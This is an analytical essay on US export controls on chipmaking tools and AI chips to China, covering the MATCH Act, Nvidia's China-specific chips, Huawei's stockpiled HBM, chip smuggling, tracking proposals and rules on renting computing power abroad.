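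By October 2024, Patel and colleagues recommended letting Western companies compete in China to sell tools that were easier to make, while the United States and its allies jointly restricted the rest. They expected the Shanghai toolmaker AMEC to take Lam's and Applied's business in relatively mature etching jobs whatever the West did, because the Chinese government subsidizes domestic tools and pressures fabs to buy them. But only Lam and TEL made the cryogenic etching tools used for advanced flash memory, so a ban on Lam alone would give TEL the Chinese market for them.

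Sales figures from the Select Committee on the CCP are consistent with the worry about TEL. In 2024, TEL sold more to already restricted Chinese companies than the three American toolmakers did together, so fabs under American restrictions still had a large Japanese supplier. The figures do not prove that TEL won the orders Lam lost, because the companies sell different mixes of tools and the total covers only one year.

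Toolmakers also object that controls speed up China's own toolmaking. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would do this, according to Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. ASML has an obvious interest, since it expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales in 2026. But a ban would at least give Chinese toolmakers more willing customers, because a fab has little reason to risk its output on an inferior local machine while it can buy the best foreign one.

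Patel and colleagues argue almost the opposite. They say Chinese fabs install domestic tools beside Western ones, run the same experiments on both, and use the results to calibrate the domestic tools. In their view, this gives Chinese toolmakers a model to copy with every Western tool sold. They cite Aixtron, a German maker of deposition equipment, which they say lost its market share after Chinese competitors copied its technology.

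Both effects are probably real, and their relative strength likely varies by tool. China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls (its *Made in China 2025* plan dates from 2015), so Dassen cannot attribute all of China's progress to them. In lithography, the controls have not yet led China to develop a replacement for ASML's machines. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC still rely heavily on ASML equipment, and that an abrupt end to sales or servicing would reduce their output. This is decent evidence that a lithography ban would hurt China in the short run, but it gives little indication of how much faster Chinese engineers would work afterward.

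Patel's advice also conflicts somewhat with his evidence. If selling a tool helps Chinese companies copy it, Western companies should be wary of selling the easier tools too. He and his co-authors can defend those sales only by arguing that the market for easy tools is already lost, which is roughly what they say. Their argument supports sudden, joint action better than gradual tightening. Welch and Schneider compare the existing approach to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which lets China replace each piece before it loses the next.

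### The MATCH Act

Congress took up the problem of allied suppliers in April 2026. A late-March draft of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) directed American officials to seek commitments from allied governments to adopt country-wide controls on the most important tools, or measures with the same practical effect. Allies would also require licenses for exports to certain Chinese facilities and for servicing equipment there, "with a licensing policy of denial".

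Van Gerven (2026) reported in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that the bill explicitly covered every DUV immersion machine. It would therefore close the gap that had left the 1980i on sale. If diplomacy failed, the United States could impose the restrictions itself. The bill is close to what Patel's side had asked for in 2024, including the matching of allied rules on servicing.

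The bill also aims to cover components. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a critical article from Chinese state media, describes its targets as the most critical machines and parts for making advanced chips. But Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that a later version dropped some restrictions after allies and American tech companies objected. That version kept the country-wide ban on ASML's immersion machines.

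European objections are mostly about who has the right to decide. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Patel and his co-authors predicted this diplomatic backlash to a 0% threshold.

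Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). CSIS raises a problem that is not among Patel's four objections. Memory chips are scarce, and most forecasters expect the shortage to last well into the 2030s. If CXMT and YMTC lost access to ASML's machines or engineers, prices could rise for American datacenters and electronics makers as well.

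The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that a Senate amendment to the defense bill would include it, along with two bills on AI chips. The White House still opposed all three in late August, according to Semafor. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico.

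Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. As of December 4, the act was therefore on course to be added to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed it and the combined text was still to come.

Faisal also reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls, and that negotiators had softened the servicing terms. ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. The difference could be small, because a license requirement works like a ban if officials refuse every application, as the March draft called for allied governments to do.

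## AI chips, memory and rented computing power

New fabs take years to build, but Chinese AI companies need processors now. They can buy the weaker chips that Nvidia designs for China, buy Huawei's Ascend chips, pay smugglers for restricted chips, or rent computing power in another country. Patel and his co-authors have described gaps in the controls on all four of these sources.

### Nvidia's chips for China

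In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved). A chip below either threshold was legal, so Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. Patel and colleagues wrote that the modified chips performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them.

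Chinese designers who relied on TSMC tried the same workaround. SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* describes how Biren cut the number of links on its BR100 chip from eight to seven, lowering the total speed from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second. US officials had no way to confirm that the eighth link was off.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so the limit of 4,800 on what is now called total processing performance (TPP) applied on its own. BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. This stops a designer from splitting one powerful chip into several small, legal ones and linking them together. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate the H100's TPP and performance density. The chip performs 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,978.9 × 8,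 or about 15,831. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimeters gives a density of 19.4, against a limit of 5.92.

Patel and his co-authors first thought that Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules", even with an entirely new design. Sixteen days later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported "to our surprise" that Nvidia had three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. One was over 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference (running a trained model). *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the same figure for the H20.

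The H20 complied with the export limits because they covered arithmetic speed but not memory. During inference a processor often waits for data, so ample memory can make up for slow arithmetic. The H20 has more memory than the H100 but far less computing power. Patel and his co-authors were right that Nvidia could not export chips with fast arithmetic under the new rules, but wrong that no legal chip could run large AI models efficiently. By January 2025 they counted more than a million legally shipped chips of this kind, including some from AMD and Intel.

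### Huawei's foreign dies and memory

Huawei's Ascend processors need logic dies, which do the computing, and stacks of HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, up from 507,000 in 2024, with the help of stockpiled foreign dies and HBM. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei in breach of the controls, and these kept production going while SMIC struggled to make its own.

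The authors believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get networking chips and datacenter CPUs from TSMC, which would free SMIC's capacity for AI chips. BIS has since tightened checks on such orders. Under its November 2026 rule, chip factories and packaging companies start by presuming that certain advanced chips are restricted datacenter processors. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when BIS has not approved the chip's designer.

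By then, Patel and his colleagues thought memory was the tighter limit. They counted 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Huawei's more advanced Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Samsung shipped 7 million of the stacks in December 2024, between the day BIS announced its HBM ban and the day companies had to comply. Those 7 million are enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei's forecast output for 2025.

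Schneider had predicted planes full of HBM flying to China over the holidays. Patel was more forgiving on the day of the announcement. He told Welch and Schneider that sellers had to deal with existing stock, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted an older type called HBM2E. His firm's later estimates, which outsiders cannot easily check, imply that China got more than half of its foreign HBM because of the delay. The 2025 article says the ban covered only memory more advanced than HBM2E, whereas CSIS says it covered HBM2E too. CSIS's reading fits Patel's explanation better, because sellers would not have needed extra time to sell memory that stayed legal.

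Patel and his colleagues expected the stock of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on CXMT. They estimated that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

Their own totals suggest the stock should have lasted longer. If every Ascend shipped in 2024 and 2025 used eight stacks, Huawei would have needed 10.5 million stacks, leaving 2.5 million, enough for about 310,000 more chips. Packaging losses or purchases by other Chinese chip designers might explain the difference.

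It is still unclear whether Huawei's output fell in 2026. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* calls China's production of chips and memory "meager", a description that fits the forecast but doesn't measure output. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a November *New York Times* report that Huawei had become central to China's AI push. That could be true even if Huawei's output was low, as long as Nvidia's chips were even scarcer.

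The forecast also assumed that CXMT would be slow to convert its production lines. According to the 2025 article, CXMT could still buy Japanese tools for the vertical connections that run through an HBM stack, and Chinese packaging firms could do the stacking. It therefore argued that the controls on HBM equipment should cover all of China, since CXMT could otherwise pass the restricted steps to another company.

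### When to sell China better chips

The US government had banned sales of the H20 to China but by September 2025 was preparing to license them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume such sales to restart China's exports of rare earths. Patel and his colleagues accepted sales of the H20 but wanted better chips allowed only after China had shipped a rival to the H20E, a version of the H20 with more memory, "in significant volumes".

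They particularly opposed the B30A, a proposed chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. It would offer half the performance of the top model, perhaps at half the price, so a Chinese company could buy two. They rejected supporters' argument that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology. China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, they said, and imports would only help its AI companies until Huawei could supply them.

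President Trump refused China Nvidia's B30A chip, according to IFP, but in January 2026 BIS began allowing case-by-case exports of Nvidia's H200. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power and 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A. Cao reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the H200's TPP of 15,832 is more than three times the 2023 limit and higher than that of any Chinese chip then on the market.

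This went against Patel's advice. He and his colleagues thought the Ascend 910C was arguably comparable to the H20E, but they forecast at most 300,000 of them, which was hardly a significant volume. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to IFP. Analysts told Cao that the H200 would add to China's computing power without directly threatening domestic chips, which supports Patel's view that American sales would not hold Huawei back.

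Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders plan to attach to the defense bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The act would not ban the H200 outright, because it is one generation older, but would give Congress 30 days to block a license for it.

### Smuggling and chip tracking

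Some restricted hardware reaches China illegally. Patel and his colleagues described how two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that contained Samsung HBM, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis told the US government in January 2025 and later published the story. Patel and his colleagues believe the trade then stopped, because the companies' revenue returned to normal. The drop in revenue is reasonable evidence about these two sellers but not much evidence about others.

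In January 2025, Patel and his co-authors wrote that middlemen were re-exporting restricted Nvidia chips from countries where the chips were legal. In November 2026, Patel and colleagues estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

In December, Nanos and colleagues published some of the evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap is innocent, because China records where imports were made, while Taiwan records where it ships its exports. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures for this trade.

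The price is better evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the authors argue that only AI hardware costs that much. They estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. But BIS was licensing H200s for much of that year, and a server full of licensed chips would also be expensive. The statistics are good evidence that AI servers reached China by this route, but they don't distinguish smuggled servers from legal ones.

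American prosecutors have confirmed that chip smuggling exists. Huang and Nvidia denied it until the Justice Department brought indictments in 2025, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On December 3, 2026, Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. US policymakers are also examining Megaspeed, a Singapore datacenter company. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. This evidence shows that Nvidia's original denial was wrong, but it doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis's totals.

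The Chip Security Act, another of the bills attached to the defense package, would make companies track advanced chips after export. They could use inspections, written attestations or signals that a chip sends when it comes online. In 2025 Patel and his colleagues dismissed location tracking as "technically intractable and easy to bypass". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible".

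Nvidia was more positive in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying *MIT Technology Review*, quotes him describing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

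Foster's account undermines the claim that Nvidia could not build a tracking system, but it does not address Patel's point that smugglers could bypass one. A chip in a sealed network might never send its signal, though tracking could still help if a missing signal prompted an inspection. Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. That should help with cooperative customers, but smugglers would have good reason to avoid running it.

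### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips instead of smuggling them. In September 2025 Patel and his colleagues wrote that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could use Nvidia's best Blackwell chips through Oracle and Google, and that it had trained its Seed models on an American cloud in the United States. Companies were building about 3 gigawatts of datacenter capacity in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

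The authors had mixed feelings about Chinese labs renting chips abroad. They conceded that renting lets the labs train advanced models, and that it could also let them run those models for customers and take business from American companies. But American officials can inspect chips in Malaysia more easily than in China, and Washington can cut off access. The authors thought China would still need chips at home, because its government does not let large amounts of data leave the country.

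Washington could stop a lab's next training run by cutting off its access to rented computing power, but the lab would keep every model it had already trained. Washington would also have to know which customers to cut off, so cloud companies would need to monitor what their customers do.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required some of that monitoring. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could not buy them. Every other country could import up to the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Approved cloud companies could import more. The rule classed each buyer by the home country of its ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counted as Chinese.

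Patel, Nishball and Xie found a gap in the licensing rules. A customer in the middle tier could buy up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or the equivalent of 1,699 H100s, without a license. Smugglers who already bought in small batches could continue, though they would leave more of a paper trail.

In their report, they also accused Microsoft, Amazon and Google of "regulatory capture", because the rule favored them over foreign rivals. They complained that cloud companies would have to track what their largest customers were doing. They thought the rule was justified if AI was about to decide the balance of world power, but shortsighted if AI's economic effects took longer. By November 2026, though, Patel and his colleagues preferred rules of this kind to a ban on renting computing power.

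BIS instead restricted the renting directly. That month, it began requiring a license for datacenters that provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is only about 758 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips across linked sites. Datacenters that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

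The rule seems to have had quick effects. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused related loans. But they also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build datacenters in the United States and use them from abroad.

The AI Overwatch Act also targets Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas datacenters. If Congress passes it, a future administration could not drop those limits as easily as BIS withdrew the diffusion rule.
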